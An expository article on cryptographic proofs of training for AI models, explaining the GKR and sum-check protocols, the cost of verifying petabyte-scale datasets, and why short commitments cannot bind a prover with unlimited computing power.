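# Training data at petabyte scale and proofs that hold against unbounded cheaters

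## What is claimed about a training dataset, and who must be convinced

A proof of training is a cryptographic method that lets an AI developer convince an outsider that its model resulted from running a stated training procedure on a stated dataset. Here, "model" means the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the system responds to an input. The method belongs to verifiable computing, a branch of computer science that began in the 1980s and studies how a party with little computing power can check the work of one with much more.

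The claim to verify is that a model's weights result from a stated procedure run on a stated dataset. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) formalises this claim. A developer trains on an ordered dataset D\* and obtains weights W\*, using settings M, which include everything needed to repeat the run, such as the model's design, optimiser, loss function and random seeds. If D\* breaks a rule, a dishonest developer will report some other dataset D. A sound protocol accepts honest reports and rejects false ones, each with high probability. Choi and colleagues had in mind regulators, who might want to know how much data went into a model or whether that data included texts on writing cyber-exploits. They also mention that countries building militarily significant systems may not trust each other's claims about them, which makes limits hard to agree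 on.

The procedure has to include the starting point. Anyone can fake a training record by declaring that the run began at W\*, as Choi and colleagues point out, and real runs do not always begin from random numbers. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers transplanted part of its predecessor's weights into it before training it on about 12 trillion further tokens (words or fragments of words). A true statement about those tokens would leave out everything that shaped the predecessor. The claim also assumes that the dataset exists before training starts. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the protocol of Choi and colleagues does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the data are generated during the run. The claim best fits pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from a large body of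 text.

Choi and colleagues reject the obvious check, repeating the training, because a government that did this routinely would spend as much on computing as all the developers it audits combined. Small hardware differences also mean that two runs never end in exactly the same weights.

### Proofs and arguments

Verifiable computing offers a check that takes less computation. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (Thaler, 2023) describes two parties, a prover and a verifier. The prover, here the company or state that trained the model, makes the claim. The verifier, an inspector or a rival state, checks it with far less computing power. Both hold an input x. The prover announces a value y and claims that it equals f(x), where f is an agreed computation. For training, x is the dataset with its settings, f is the training procedure and y is the weights. The two then exchange messages. The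 verifier uses randomness to choose its questions, and accepts or rejects the claim at the end.

The soundness error is the highest probability that the verifier accepts a false claim, whatever strategy the prover follows. Theorists tolerate an error as large as 1/3 because repetition shrinks it. If the verifier never rejects an honest prover, twenty independent runs reduce the error from 1/3 to less than one in three billion. Practical systems aim for about 2⁻¹²⁸.

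An interactive proof works because the prover cannot foresee the next question, so its transcript convinces only the party who asked the questions, unlike a written mathematical proof, which convinces whoever reads it. An inspector's transcript will not convince an ally unless the ally trusts that the inspector chose the questions at random and did not arrange them with the prover. Every state that doubts the claim must therefore ask its own questions or trust someone who did.

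Freivalds' algorithm, from 1977, is a small example of a proof. The prover gives the verifier a matrix C and claims that it is the product of two n × n matrices A and B, with all arithmetic done modulo a prime p. The verifier draws a random number r, forms the column x = (1, r, r², …, rⁿ⁻¹), and checks whether Cx equals A(Bx). For n = 1,000 this takes about three million multiplications, compared with a billion for the schoolbook product. If even one entry of C is wrong, subtracting the true row from the row with the error gives the coefficients of a nonzero polynomial of degree at most n − 1, and the verifier misses the error only if r is a root. The polynomial has at most n − 1 roots, so the soundness error is at most (n − 1)/p, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ when p = 2⁶¹ − 1. This bound doesn't depend on the prover's computing power, because the prover must fix C before the verifier draws r, and no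 wrong C passes the check for more than n − 1 values of r.

Checking a hashed password is an example of an argument. Alice picks a random password x and publishes z = h(x), where h is a one-way function, meaning it is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. Later somebody who claims to be Alice sends Bob a string, and Bob checks that it hashes to z. An impostor with enough computing power could search until some string passed, so Bob relies on a hardness assumption, the belief that a certain computation is out of everyone's reach. Thaler defines an argument as an interactive proof whose soundness need hold only against provers that run in polynomial time, meaning their number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

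By this standard, most "proofs of training" are arguments. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a scheme for language models, is sound against every *efficient* malicious prover. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) assumes a trainer with bounded computing power who cannot find two inputs with the same hash. The definition in Choi and colleagues also covers only "computationally-feasible" adversaries. None of the three guarantees soundness against a prover with unlimited computing power.

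Some protocols hold even against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power. The best known of the efficient ones is GKR, presented in *Delegating Computation* and named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. An honest prover needs only polynomial time. The verifier's running time is (n + d) · polylog(n), where n is the length of the input, d is the depth of the computation (the number of layers when it is written as a circuit of additions and multiplications), and polylog(n) is some power of log n. This saves the verifier a lot of time when a long computation has a short input. Training a model is also a long computation, but its input is very long, and the n term comes from a final check that depends on all of it.

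The stronger guarantee matters more between rival states than between a cloud provider and its customer. The customer has little reason to suppose that the provider can secretly reverse a standard hash function. Rival states may both employ cryptanalysts, and neither publishes everything its cryptanalysts find. A state that accepts an argument from the other therefore relies on an estimate of what the other side's mathematicians and machines cannot do. The lack of a known shortcut is poor evidence for that estimate, since a state that had found one would keep it secret. The prover may also have years to work between publishing a digest (a short string computed from the data) and facing an inspection. A check like Freivalds' needs no such estimate, because the error depends only on n and p, and both governments can calculate it before they sign. It is open to dispute how realistic the worry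 is for a well-studied hash function, and how important it is compared with a cruder kind of cheating, in which the inspector gets a sound proof about the wrong dataset.

### A dataset the verifier holds and a dataset only the prover holds

Thaler's definition gives the input x to both the prover and the verifier. In many discussions of AI training, the verifier has no copy of the data, and it is easy to apply a guarantee from the first setting to the second without noticing the difference.

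*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *auditing*, in which the verifier has access to the training data, from *certification*, in which it does not. In certification, the prover makes claims relative to a dataset to which it has committed, meaning that it has sent a short message intended to fix the data without revealing them. Basic GKR fits auditing because the protocol ends with a claim about the input values, which "are known to the verifier" (MIT lecture notes, *GKR Protocol*, 2026).

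When the data are secret, the prover claims to have some dataset that leads to y, rather than claiming that f(x) = y for an x the verifier can see. *ZKBoost* (2026), a scheme for models built from decision trees, requires that any prover who produces a valid proof must "know" such a dataset. Proving only that one exists would be too weak. In the password example, if every possible z is the hash of something, then "there is a string that hashes to z" is always true, and the verifier learns nothing from it. Similarly, Choi and colleagues describe attackers who synthesise batches of training examples so that the next update pushes the weights in a direction of the attacker's choosing. An inspector therefore learns little about which dataset the developer used from a proof that some dataset leads to W\*.

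A treaty inspector needs more than proof that the prover knows a dataset, because the prover could know two. The claim must be tied to one particular dataset, and the inspector must have reason to believe that this was the real one. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties the claim to a dataset with public digests, and soundness depends on the prover being unable to open a commitment in two ways. Tan and colleagues assume that the committed data are authentic and exclude attacks by a provider who forges them from their threat model. They say that earlier work on proofs of training makes the same assumption. It is reasonable for a company that buys its data from a trusted source, but when a state is under inspection, the authenticity of its data is in dispute.

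The prover can turn a secret dataset into a shared one by sending all of it to the verifier, and the two then run GKR. Thaler describes this as the naive protocol for secret inputs and spends little time on it, because the communication and the verifier's work both grow in proportion to the size of the secret. He does credit it with one advantage over a short hash-based commitment, which is that its soundness is statistical and so holds against a prover with unlimited computing power. How impractical the protocol is depends on how many bytes the prover would have to send.

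### How many bytes

*Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, lists a pretraining set of exactly 804,755,808,835 tokens in 806 files. Solar Open 2 was trained on about 12 trillion tokens, and *Motif 3* (2026) reports about 12.5 trillion. The large closed developers rarely publish such counts, so these may not be the largest training sets.

A program stores a token as a whole number, its position in the model's vocabulary. Two bytes can number 65,536 entries, and programmers usually allow four for larger vocabularies. Plain English text comes to something similar, since a token averages roughly four characters. At four bytes each:

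| Pretraining set | Tokens | Size | Share of a petabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metis-1.6, in *Think Twice* | 0.80 trillion | 3.2 TB | 0.3% |
| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* | 12 trillion | 48 TB | 5% |
| *Motif 3* | 12.5 trillion | 50 TB | 5% |

These token counts are approximate. Motif's developers estimate that their 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion under any of the other tokenisers they compared. Solar's total includes 1 trillion tokens drawn from the same corpus with a stricter quality filter, so it probably counts some text twice. Neither correction changes the order of magnitude. Tokenised text datasets are usually far smaller than a petabyte, which would take about 250 trillion tokens.

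Datasets reach petabytes when they contain rawer or richer material. Ten billion web pages at 100 kilobytes of raw HTML each make one petabyte, as do a billion images at one megabyte each or about 440,000 hours of video at five megabits per second. These are illustrative round numbers, not figures from any developer's inventory, but a model that learns from video could plausibly train on more than a petabyte.

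The input size depends on where the claim begins. If the developer claims only that the weights came from these tokens, the input is the token file. If the claim also covers the cleaning ("we started from this crawl and removed everything on nerve agents"), the input is the whole crawl, most of which the filters removed.

From here on, the example is a dataset of 1 PB, or 10¹⁵ bytes. Protocols such as GKR work on elements of a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, usually the integers modulo a prime. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, one element can hold any string of seven bytes but not every string of eight, so at seven bytes per element the dataset becomes a list of about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ elements. The dataset is about twenty times the size of Motif 3's corpus and three hundred times that of Metis-1.6. A check that an inspector can run at this scale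 is therefore practical for any of the text sets above, and one that is too slow for a petabyte of video may still be practical for text.

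## How the GKR protocol works and where it needs the whole input

GKR checks a long computation backwards, starting from the prover's claim about the output. The protocol replaces that claim with one about the stage just before the output, then with one about the stage before that, until the only claim left is about the input. The verifier checks this last claim itself, which requires using every element of the data. Each step relies on a few facts about polynomials over finite fields.

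### Polynomials over a finite field

The examples below use the field of 97 elements. Its members are the whole numbers from 0 to 96, and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 97. So 60 + 50 is 13, −3 is 94, and dividing by 2 means multiplying by 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which is 1. Because 97 is prime, division by any nonzero number works, and so a nonzero polynomial of degree k in one variable has at most k roots. The soundness of GKR, like that of Freivalds' check, depends on this limit. The limit fails when the modulus is not prime. For instance, x² − 1 has four roots modulo 8 (1, 3, 5 and 7).

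To turn a dataset into a polynomial, number its entries in binary. The list (3, 5, 2, 7) has entries 00, 01, 10 and 11. Its multilinear extension is the only polynomial that takes these four values at the four labels and has degree at most one in each variable:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) + 5(1 − x₁)x₂ + 2x₁(1 − x₂) + 7x₁x₂

At (0, 1) every term except the second is zero, so f equals 5, as it should. f also has a value at points that are not labels, such as (10, 20), where the four products are 171, −180, −190 and 200, or 74, 14, 4 and 6 modulo 97. The value there is 3 × 74 + 5 × 14 + 2 × 4 + 7 × 6 = 342, which is 51 modulo 97.

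Longer lists need more variables, one for each binary digit of the label. The petabyte dataset has slightly more than 2⁴⁷ elements, so its extension has 48 variables, with zeros filling the unused labels.

If someone changes the 7 to an 8, the value at (10, 20) rises by 6 to 57, and a verifier who expected 51 notices. The two extensions differ by x₁x₂, so the change goes unnoticed at a random point only if x₁ or x₂ is zero. That happens at 193 of the 9,409 points, just under 2/97 of them. More generally, by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a nonzero polynomial of total degree k vanishes at a random point with probability at most k/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field.

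A nonzero multilinear polynomial in v variables over a finite field F vanishes at a random point with probability at most v/|F|. The proof is by induction on v. Write the polynomial as A + x₁B, where A and B involve only the other v − 1 variables. If B is the zero polynomial, only A is left, and the bound holds by induction. Otherwise, by induction, B vanishes at a random point with probability at most (v − 1)/|F|. Wherever B is nonzero, exactly one value of x₁ makes A + x₁B vanish, which adds at most 1/|F|, so the total is at most v/|F|. For the petabyte dataset and the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, the polynomials for two different datasets agree at a random point with probability at most 48/(2⁶¹ − 1), or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

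This bound assumes that the data are fixed before anyone knows the point. A prover who knew that the verifier would use (10, 20) could substitute (3, 5, 5, 5), which also gives 51.

The verifier cannot skip any element either. If it has read everything except the 7, it knows only that the value is 300 plus six times an unknown number, and each of the 97 numbers in the field would give a different result. An element drops out of the sum only if its weight is zero, which requires some coordinate of the point to be 0 or 1. With 48 random coordinates modulo 2⁶¹ − 1, the chance of that is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

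### The sum-check protocol

GKR's main tool is the older sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992. *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck* (2026) describes it as converting a claim about the sum of 2ᵛ values of a polynomial into a claim about its value at one random point. Let g be a polynomial in v variables, with degree at most k in each. The prover claims that the sum of g over all 0/1 settings of its variables is H.

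1. The prover sends a polynomial g₁ in one variable. If the prover is honest, g₁(x₁) is the sum of g over all 0/1 settings of the other variables, with x₁ left free.
2. The verifier checks that g₁ has degree at most k and that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = H. It then draws a random field element r₁ and sends it to the prover.
3. The claim is now that g₁(r₁) is the sum of g(r₁, x₂, …, xᵥ) over the remaining variables. This has the same form as the first claim with one variable fewer, and the parties repeat the first two steps on it.
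4. After v rounds no variable is left. The claim is that g takes a certain value at the point (r₁, …, rᵥ), and the verifier evaluates g there to see whether it does.

Suppose H is false. If the prover sends the correct g₁, the two values do not add up to H and the verifier rejects. To pass this check, the prover has to send a different polynomial of degree at most k. This polynomial agrees with the correct one at no more than k values of r₁, so with probability at least 1 − k/|F| the next round's claim is also false. The verifier tests the last claim directly, so over v rounds the soundness error is at most vk/|F|, however powerful the prover is.

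*Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) notes that the soundness proof requires the degree check in step 2, because the bound on the number of roots depends on the degree. Without the check, a prover in the field of 97 elements could send a polynomial of degree 96 that agrees with the correct one everywhere except at 0, where it differs by the error in the claimed sum. The sum would come out right, and the verifier would detect the error only if it drew 0.

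Instead of adding up 2ᵛ terms, the verifier checks v short messages and evaluates g once. This evaluation is easy if g is a simple formula, but in GKR, g depends on the intermediate values of the whole computation, which the verifier doesn't have.

### From the output back to the input

GKR numbers the layers of the circuit from the output, layer 0, to the input, layer d. Each gate adds or multiplies two numbers from the next layer.

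The MIT notes begin with a protocol that has GKR's layer-by-layer structure but is too weak to use. The verifier asks the prover for the two values that went into the output gate and checks that they combine to the claimed output. If the output is false, at least one of the two values is false. The verifier picks one at random, asks what went into it, and continues until it reaches an input it can look up. To catch a cheating prover, the verifier may have to pick the false value at every layer, which happens with a probability of only 2⁻ᵈ for d layers, or about one in a million for twenty layers.

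GKR keeps this shape but asks about a whole layer at once. Let Vᵢ be the multilinear extension of the list of gate values in layer i. Thaler (2017), in *The GKR Protocol and Its Efficient Implementation*, writes it in terms of the next layer:

Vᵢ(z) = Σ [ addᵢ(z, b, c) · (Vᵢ₊₁(b) + Vᵢ₊₁(c)) + multᵢ(z, b, c) · Vᵢ₊₁(b) · Vᵢ₊₁(c) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of gate labels b and c in layer i + 1. The wiring function addᵢ is 1 if gate z of layer i adds gates b and c, and 0 otherwise. The function multᵢ does the same for multiplication. The protocol extends both to polynomials, as it does the gate values. When z is a gate's label, all the terms vanish except the one for the two gates that feed it. Both sides are multilinear in z, and a multilinear polynomial is determined by its values at the labels, so the equation holds at every other point too.

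The right-hand side is a sum over 0/1 settings, so the parties can run sum-check on it. If layer i + 1 has 2ˢ gates, this takes 2s rounds with three field elements in each. At the end the verifier needs the wiring functions at a random point and Vᵢ₊₁ at two random points, b\* and c\*. It cannot compute the two values of Vᵢ₊₁ without running the circuit, so it asks the prover for them.

The verifier now has two claims about layer i + 1 in place of one about layer i. GKR merges them into one, because checking each separately would double the number of claims at every layer, to about 10¹⁵ after fifty layers. Both parties take the straight line that passes through b\* at t = 0 and c\* at t = 1. The prover sends a polynomial q(t) of degree at most s, which should equal Vᵢ₊₁ along that line. The verifier checks that q(0) and q(1) match the two claimed values, draws a random t, and carries forward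 the single claim that Vᵢ₊₁ equals q(t) at that point of the line. If either claimed value was false, any q that passes the check is the wrong polynomial and agrees with the right one for at most s values of t.

The wiring functions could be an obstacle, since they describe the entire circuit. Thaler notes that when a circuit has repeated structure, the verifier can usually evaluate its wiring functions in time proportional to log S, where S is the number of gates. Training is a good candidate because it repeats the same step many times on different data. For less regular circuits, Goldwasser and colleagues have the prover supply the wiring values and prove them with a second, smaller interactive proof, provided that a program with very little memory can generate the circuit. In *On the doubly-efficient interactive proof systems of GKR* (2017), Goldreich avoids the second proof by running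 the protocol on a universal circuit, which builds the required circuit and then evaluates it.

### One honest run and two dishonest ones

On the same data (3, 5, 2, 7), a circuit computes 3 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 29. Its middle layer holds 15 and 14, and the extension of that layer is V₁(x) = 15 − x. Because the wiring is so regular, the sums are shorter than in the general formula. The output is V₁(0) + V₁(1), and V₁(z) = Σ w(z, p) · f(p, 0) · f(p, 1), summed over p = 0 and p = 1. Here f is the extension of the input and w(z, p) = (1 − z)(1 − p) + zp.

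The honest prover claims 29 and sends g(x) = 15 − x. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 29 and draws 4, so the claim becomes V₁(4) = 11. The prover then sends h(x), the product w(4, x) · f(x, 0) · f(x, 1). The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 11, draws 10 and computes h(10) = 12. To check this value, it needs f(10, 0) and f(10, 1), which the prover supplies as 90 and 25. Since w(4, 10) = 67, the verifier confirms that 67 × 90 × 25 = 12. The line through the two points gives q(t) = 90 + 32t. The verifier draws 20, so the last claim is f(10, 20) = 51.

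The table's second column shows this run. In the third column, the prover runs the protocol on (3, 5, 2, 8), though the last value in the agreed data is 7. In the fourth, the prover uses no data, claims an output of 50, and chooses each message only to satisfy the next check. The verifier's random draws are the same in all three runs.

| Step | Data (3, 5, 2, 7) | Data (3, 5, 2, 8) | No data |
|---|---|---|---|
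| Claimed output | 29 | 31 | 50 |
| g(x), with g(0) + g(1) equal to the output | 15 − x | 15 + x | 25 |
| g(4) | 11 | 19 | 25 |
| h(x), with h(0) + h(1) equal to g(4) | (7x − 3)(3 − x)(5 + 2x) | (7x − 3)(3 − x)(5 + 3x) | 61 |
| h(10) | 12 | 75 | 61 |
| Claims for f(10, 0) and f(10, 1), whose product times 67 must equal h(10) | 90 and 25 | 90 and 35 | 1 and 40 |
| Final claim for f(10, 20) | 51 | 57 | 5 |
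| Actual f(10, 20) for the agreed data | 51 | 51 | 51 |

Every check above the last row passes in all three columns. Only the input check, which compares the last two rows, distinguishes the honest run from the others. A verifier who skips it will accept any output the prover claims. The fourth column shows that such a verifier does not learn even that some dataset leads to the claimed output, because the prover in that column never had one.

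The soundness proof by Goldwasser and colleagues also depends on the input check. It starts from a false claim about the output. If the verifier accepts, the input check has passed, so the last claim is true, and a false claim must have turned into a true one at some layer. At any given layer this has a probability of at most 7mδ/|F|, where m is the number of coordinates in a gate's label and δ bounds the degree of the wiring polynomials. Sum-check contributes 6mδ/|F| of this and the merging step the rest. Over d layers, the soundness error is at most 7mdδ/|F|. If the verifier skips the input check, the last claim may be false even when the verifier accepts, so the argument doesn't apply.

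### What the protocol costs

In the main theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier runs in time n · poly(d, log S), where poly means some fixed power of the quantities in brackets. It needs very little memory because between layers it keeps only the layer number, the current point and the claimed value. The prover and verifier exchange d · polylog(S) bits.

The second half of the theorem is that the verifier runs in time poly(d, log S), without the factor n, if someone gives it the value of the input's extension at one random point. Goldwasser and colleagues call the input check the verifier's "heaviest" computation. The check doesn't depend on the circuit, so a longer or more complicated training procedure makes it no harder, but it takes one full pass over the data. In Thaler's version, the verifier runs in time O(n + d log S) when the circuit's wiring is regular.

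The verifier must also read the model's weights, which are the circuit's outputs. When a circuit has many outputs, the verifier starts by evaluating the extension of the claimed outputs at a random point. For a model with a trillion weights, this means reading a trillion numbers, far fewer than the elements in a petabyte of data.

The honest prover runs in polynomial time, but how long it takes depends on the implementation and the circuit. According to Thaler, a direct implementation takes time proportional to S³, which is far too slow for a training run. Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler reduced this to S log S in 2012, and Thaler says it can be proportional to S for circuits made of many independent copies of the same computation. Parts of a training step have that form, because the step processes many examples in parallel. Even so, the developer must redo the training arithmetic in a finite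 field, with extra work for each gate. The developer also needs the gate values in the reverse of the order in which training produces them, and so must store them all or recompute them.

### Training is a deep computation

GKR works best when a computation is wide and shallow. Training is deep because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. The number of layers is the number of steps times the depth of one step, and GKR's communication grows in proportion to that total.

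Suppose a training run has 100,000 steps, each 10,000 layers deep, with 2⁵³ gates in a layer. These round numbers are assumptions, not figures from any developer. The run would have a billion layers and about 10²⁵ gates. Each layer needs 106 sum-check rounds of three field elements, plus 54 elements for the merging polynomial, or 372 elements in all. The verifier receives about 3.7 × 10¹¹ elements, or 3 terabytes. This is less than 0.3% of the number of elements in the petabyte dataset, so the dataset is still far larger than the proof. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, the soundness error is about one in nine million, and a larger field would reduce it.

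The number of rounds is a bigger problem. There are about 10¹¹, and the parties cannot run them in parallel, because the prover must commit to each message before it sees the next random number. With the two machines in one room and 10 microseconds per exchange, the protocol takes about 12 days. At a millisecond per exchange, which is fast for a connection between cities, it takes more than three years.

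Other proofs exist for deep computations, but they don't help much here. Goldwasser and colleagues show that every polynomial-time computation has an interactive proof whose verifier needs very little memory. But the verifier's running time is bounded only by some polynomial in n, so it may take longer than reading the data many times. Goldreich mentions a later proof by Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum that needs only a constant number of rounds. Its verifier takes slightly more than linear time in n, plus a term that is polynomial in the memory the computation uses. Training needs at least enough memory to hold the weights, so that term could be enormous for a large model.

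Splitting the run at checkpoints, the obvious remedy, gives the verifier more inputs to check. The developer sends the verifier the state of training at several points, and the parties run GKR on each segment separately and in parallel. The input of each segment is its share of the data together with its starting checkpoint. The verifier has to evaluate the extension of that checkpoint, as it does for the data, and also has to read the checkpoint as the claimed output of the previous segment.

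A checkpoint must contain everything that the next step uses. For a model with a trillion weights and an optimiser that keeps two more numbers per weight, at four bytes a number, that is 12 terabytes. Eighty checkpoints would shorten the 12 days to less than four hours but add 960 terabytes, about as much as the dataset. For a 50-terabyte text corpus like Motif 3's, four checkpoints would take up about as much space as the data. The verifier could ask for a commitment to each checkpoint instead, but a short commitment would again require the assumption about the prover's computing power that GKR was meant to avoid.

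### Floating-point arithmetic

GKR assumes exact arithmetic in a finite field, but training uses floating-point numbers, which computers round after every operation. The usual solution is to encode rounded numbers as field elements and prove that computation exactly. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2025) argues that the proved computation then often differs from the intended one, or the encoding adds a heavy overhead. The paper presents a version of sum-check in which both parties compute approximately. The prover claims that a sum is close to H, and the verifier accepts each message if it is consistent to within a tolerance.

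When the verifier tolerates small errors, counting roots is no longer enough to bound a prover's chance of cheating. In the exact protocol, a cheating prover gains nothing in a round unless its polynomial happens to agree with the correct one at the random point. With tolerances, it can reduce a large error a little in each round until the error is small enough for the verifier to accept. Bitan and colleagues describe such a strategy and bound how well any strategy can do. Their bound is the classical soundness error plus a term that shrinks as the initial error grows relative to the tolerance. They left the application to GKR for later work.

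Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, give a version of GKR that tolerates approximate arithmetic in circuits over the complex numbers. The verifier accepts every honest prover whose output lies within a small distance Δ₀ of the exact result. If the output is further away than a larger distance Δ, the verifier rejects with high probability, whatever computing power the prover has. All the random points come from the unit circle in the complex plane, where a polynomial that is large somewhere is rarely small at a random point. GKR usually merges two claims by using the line between their points, but that line leaves the circle, so they combine the claims with a random coefficient that also lies on the circle. They set the tolerances backwards from the input check, so that a large error in the output is still detectable there.

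This is the closest match yet between unconditional soundness and the arithmetic that developers use, but it isn't practical for a whole training run. The precision that Das and colleagues prove sufficient grows roughly in proportion to depth. For the billion-layer run above, their bound would require more than 10¹¹ bits per number, even ignoring constants. Fewer bits may be enough, since this is an upper bound on the precision needed. But even with a better analysis, the guarantee would concern the exact result, and an honest developer who trained in ordinary 16- or 32-bit arithmetic may have weights further than Δ₀ from it. Checking one training step at a time would keep rounding errors small, but with a 12-terabyte checkpoint after each of 100,000 steps, the verifier would have to read 1.2 exabytes, over a thousand times the size of the dataset.

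The approximate version still requires the input check. After the last layer, the verifier itself evaluates the extension of the input at two points. Das and colleagues give the verifier's total running time as (n + 1) times a polynomial in the depth, log S and the precision.

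## Why a short digest cannot bind an unbounded prover

An inspector who cannot read a petabyte would like the developer to do the input check. The developer would publish a 32-byte digest of the dataset before the protocol starts, and at the end announce the extension's value at the random point, with evidence that the value comes from the dataset behind the digest. Practical proofs of training work roughly this way, which is one reason they are arguments and not proofs. A better hash function would not change that, because the problem is the digest's length.

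### Hiding and binding

A digest used like this is a commitment. The prover sends it in the commit phase. Later, in the opening phase, the prover reveals all or part of the committed value, along with whatever the verifier needs to check it against the digest. Damgård and Nielsen (2002) describe two basic properties. A commitment is hiding if the verifier cannot learn the value before the opening, and binding if the prover cannot change the value after committing. Each property can hold unconditionally or only under a hardness assumption.

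A hash tree is a tree of hashes whose short root serves as the digest of a dataset and lets the prover open single entries. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) defines a hash tree as binding if no polynomial-time cheater has more than a negligible chance of producing one root and two accepted openings that give different values for the same entry. This is computational binding, and statistical binding extends it to cheaters with unlimited computing power. *Practical relativistic bit commitment* (Lunghi, Kaniewski and colleagues, 2014) measures statistical binding for a commitment to a single bit. Let p₀ be the prover's chance of success if the verifier demands, right after the commit phase, that it open the commitment as 0, and let p₁ be its chance for 1. The commitment is ε-binding if p₀ + p₁ is at most 1 + ε for every strategy.

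The inspector needs the commitment to be binding, and the developer, whose data may be a trade or state secret, wants it to be hiding. A single prover cannot offer both unconditionally. If its message reveals nothing about the value, the message is consistent with every value, and an unbounded prover can compute an opening for any of them. Lunghi and colleagues note that exchanging quantum messages does not remove this limit.

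### The counting argument

A petabyte is 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, so there are 2^(8×10¹⁵) possible datasets of that size but only 2²⁵⁶ possible 256-bit digests. On average, each digest belongs to 2^(8×10¹⁵ − 256) datasets. Almost every dataset shares its digest with others, because at most 2²⁵⁶ datasets can each have a digest to themselves.

Suppose two datasets D and D′ have the same digest. An honest developer who holds D′ would publish that digest and later open it as D′, and the verifier must accept, or it would reject honest developers. A dishonest developer who trained on D can publish the same digest and send the same opening. The verifier receives identical messages in both cases, so it must accept both. This holds for any digest function. Finding D′ may take longer than the age of the universe, but an unbounded prover can try every dataset. How close a state could come to finding D′ depends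 on the hash function.

Datasets that share a digest can consist of ordinary documents. There are 58! ways to order 58 documents, or about 2.3 × 10⁷⁸, but only about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ possible 256-bit digests, so at least two orderings must share a digest whatever the digest function. A cheater needs a harmless corpus with the same digest as the forbidden one. Counting alone doesn't guarantee that one exists, since a digest's first bit could record whether a forbidden phrase occurs. For a hash function whose outputs look random, though, one almost certainly exists. If a harmless corpus has 300 places where either of two wordings would do, it has 2³⁰⁰ versions, and about 2⁴⁴ of them should have the digest of the forbidden corpus.

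The small example from the last section shows how this defeats the input check. Let the public digest be the sum of the entries modulo 97, which is 17 for (3, 5, 2, 7). The prover with no data publishes 17, claims an output of 50, passes every earlier check and then needs f(10, 20) to be 5 instead of 51. The list (0, 2, 8, 7) also adds up to 17, and its extension at (10, 20) is 28 + 32 + 42 = 102, which is 5 modulo 97. It is one of 9,409 lists with both the required digest and the required value at (10, 20). The prover opens its digest as this list, and the verifier accepts 50, although the correct output is 29 for the real data and 56 for the substitute.

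A stronger proof at the opening would not help. Suppose the prover gave an unconditionally sound proof that some list has digest 17 and the value 5 at (10, 20). Such a list exists, so the proof is valid, but the verifier has still accepted a false output. For the petabyte dataset, the digest and the final value together impose about 317 bits of conditions, so an average of 2^(8×10¹⁵ − 317) datasets satisfy them. Even a one-terabyte digest would leave about 2^(7.99×10¹⁵).

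Replacing the digest with a conversation fails for the same reason. Once the verifier has asked its questions, if the developer's answers are together shorter than the data, at least two different datasets lead to the same answers.

### What the argument assumes

The argument applies to a single prover, a public digest function, a digest much shorter than the data, and a verifier that has not seen the data. It does not rule out checking the data without a digest, either by reading all of it, as the verifier does in basic GKR, or by sampling a copy that the prover cannot change.

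This limit does not rule out a verifier with secret randomness. A verifier that reads the data once can evaluate the data's extension at a secret point and keep the result. Many other datasets have the same value at that point, but the prover cannot tell which ones. Making the digest function secret is not enough if the developer computes the digest, because the developer would then know the function. The verifier, or a device it trusts, has to read the data.

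A verifier with partial knowledge of the data can also do better than the count suggests. Chen and colleagues use a short checksum that binds even an unbounded prover, as long as the prover's string is within ρ changes of some fixed reference. The checksum consists of 2ρ field elements and comes from a Reed–Solomon code, a standard error-correcting code. Different strings can have the same checksum, but only if they differ in more than 2ρ places. Any two strings within ρ changes of the reference differ in at most 2ρ places, so at most one of them can match the checksum.

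For the petabyte dataset, at seven bytes per element, a checksum that tolerates 1,000 changed elements takes 14 kilobytes, and one that tolerates changes to 1% of the elements takes 20 terabytes. The protocols of Chen and colleagues use other steps to keep the prover's string close to the reference, including spot checks against a trusted source of answers. In an inspection, the developer can substitute a dataset that differs almost everywhere unless the inspector already has a reliable way to check it against the real one.

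### Commitments as long as the data

If the commitment can be as long as the data, statistical binding is easy. The developer can send the dataset itself, as in Thaler's naive protocol, or a losslessly compressed copy, but both reveal all of the data.

Das and colleagues' approximate version of GKR uses a commitment scheme that Moni Naor published in 1991, which keeps the data secret from a verifier with limited computing power. The scheme needs a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches a random seed of κ bits (typically 128) into 3κ bits that look random to any such verifier.

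1. The verifier sends a random string R of 3κ bits.
2. To commit to the bit 0, the prover draws a fresh seed s and sends G(s). To commit to 1, it sends G(s) ⊕ R, where ⊕ adds two strings bit by bit without carrying.
3. To open the commitment, the prover reveals the bit and the seed.

To open a commitment in two ways, a cheating prover needs seeds s₀ and s₁ such that G(s₀) = G(s₁) ⊕ R, which means R must equal G(s₀) ⊕ G(s₁). There are at most 2^(2κ) pairs of seeds, so at most that many of the 2^(3κ) possible values of R allow cheating. The verifier picks one of these with probability at most 2^(−κ). If it picks any other R, even an unbounded prover cannot open a commitment in two ways. The same R can be used for every bit of the dataset.

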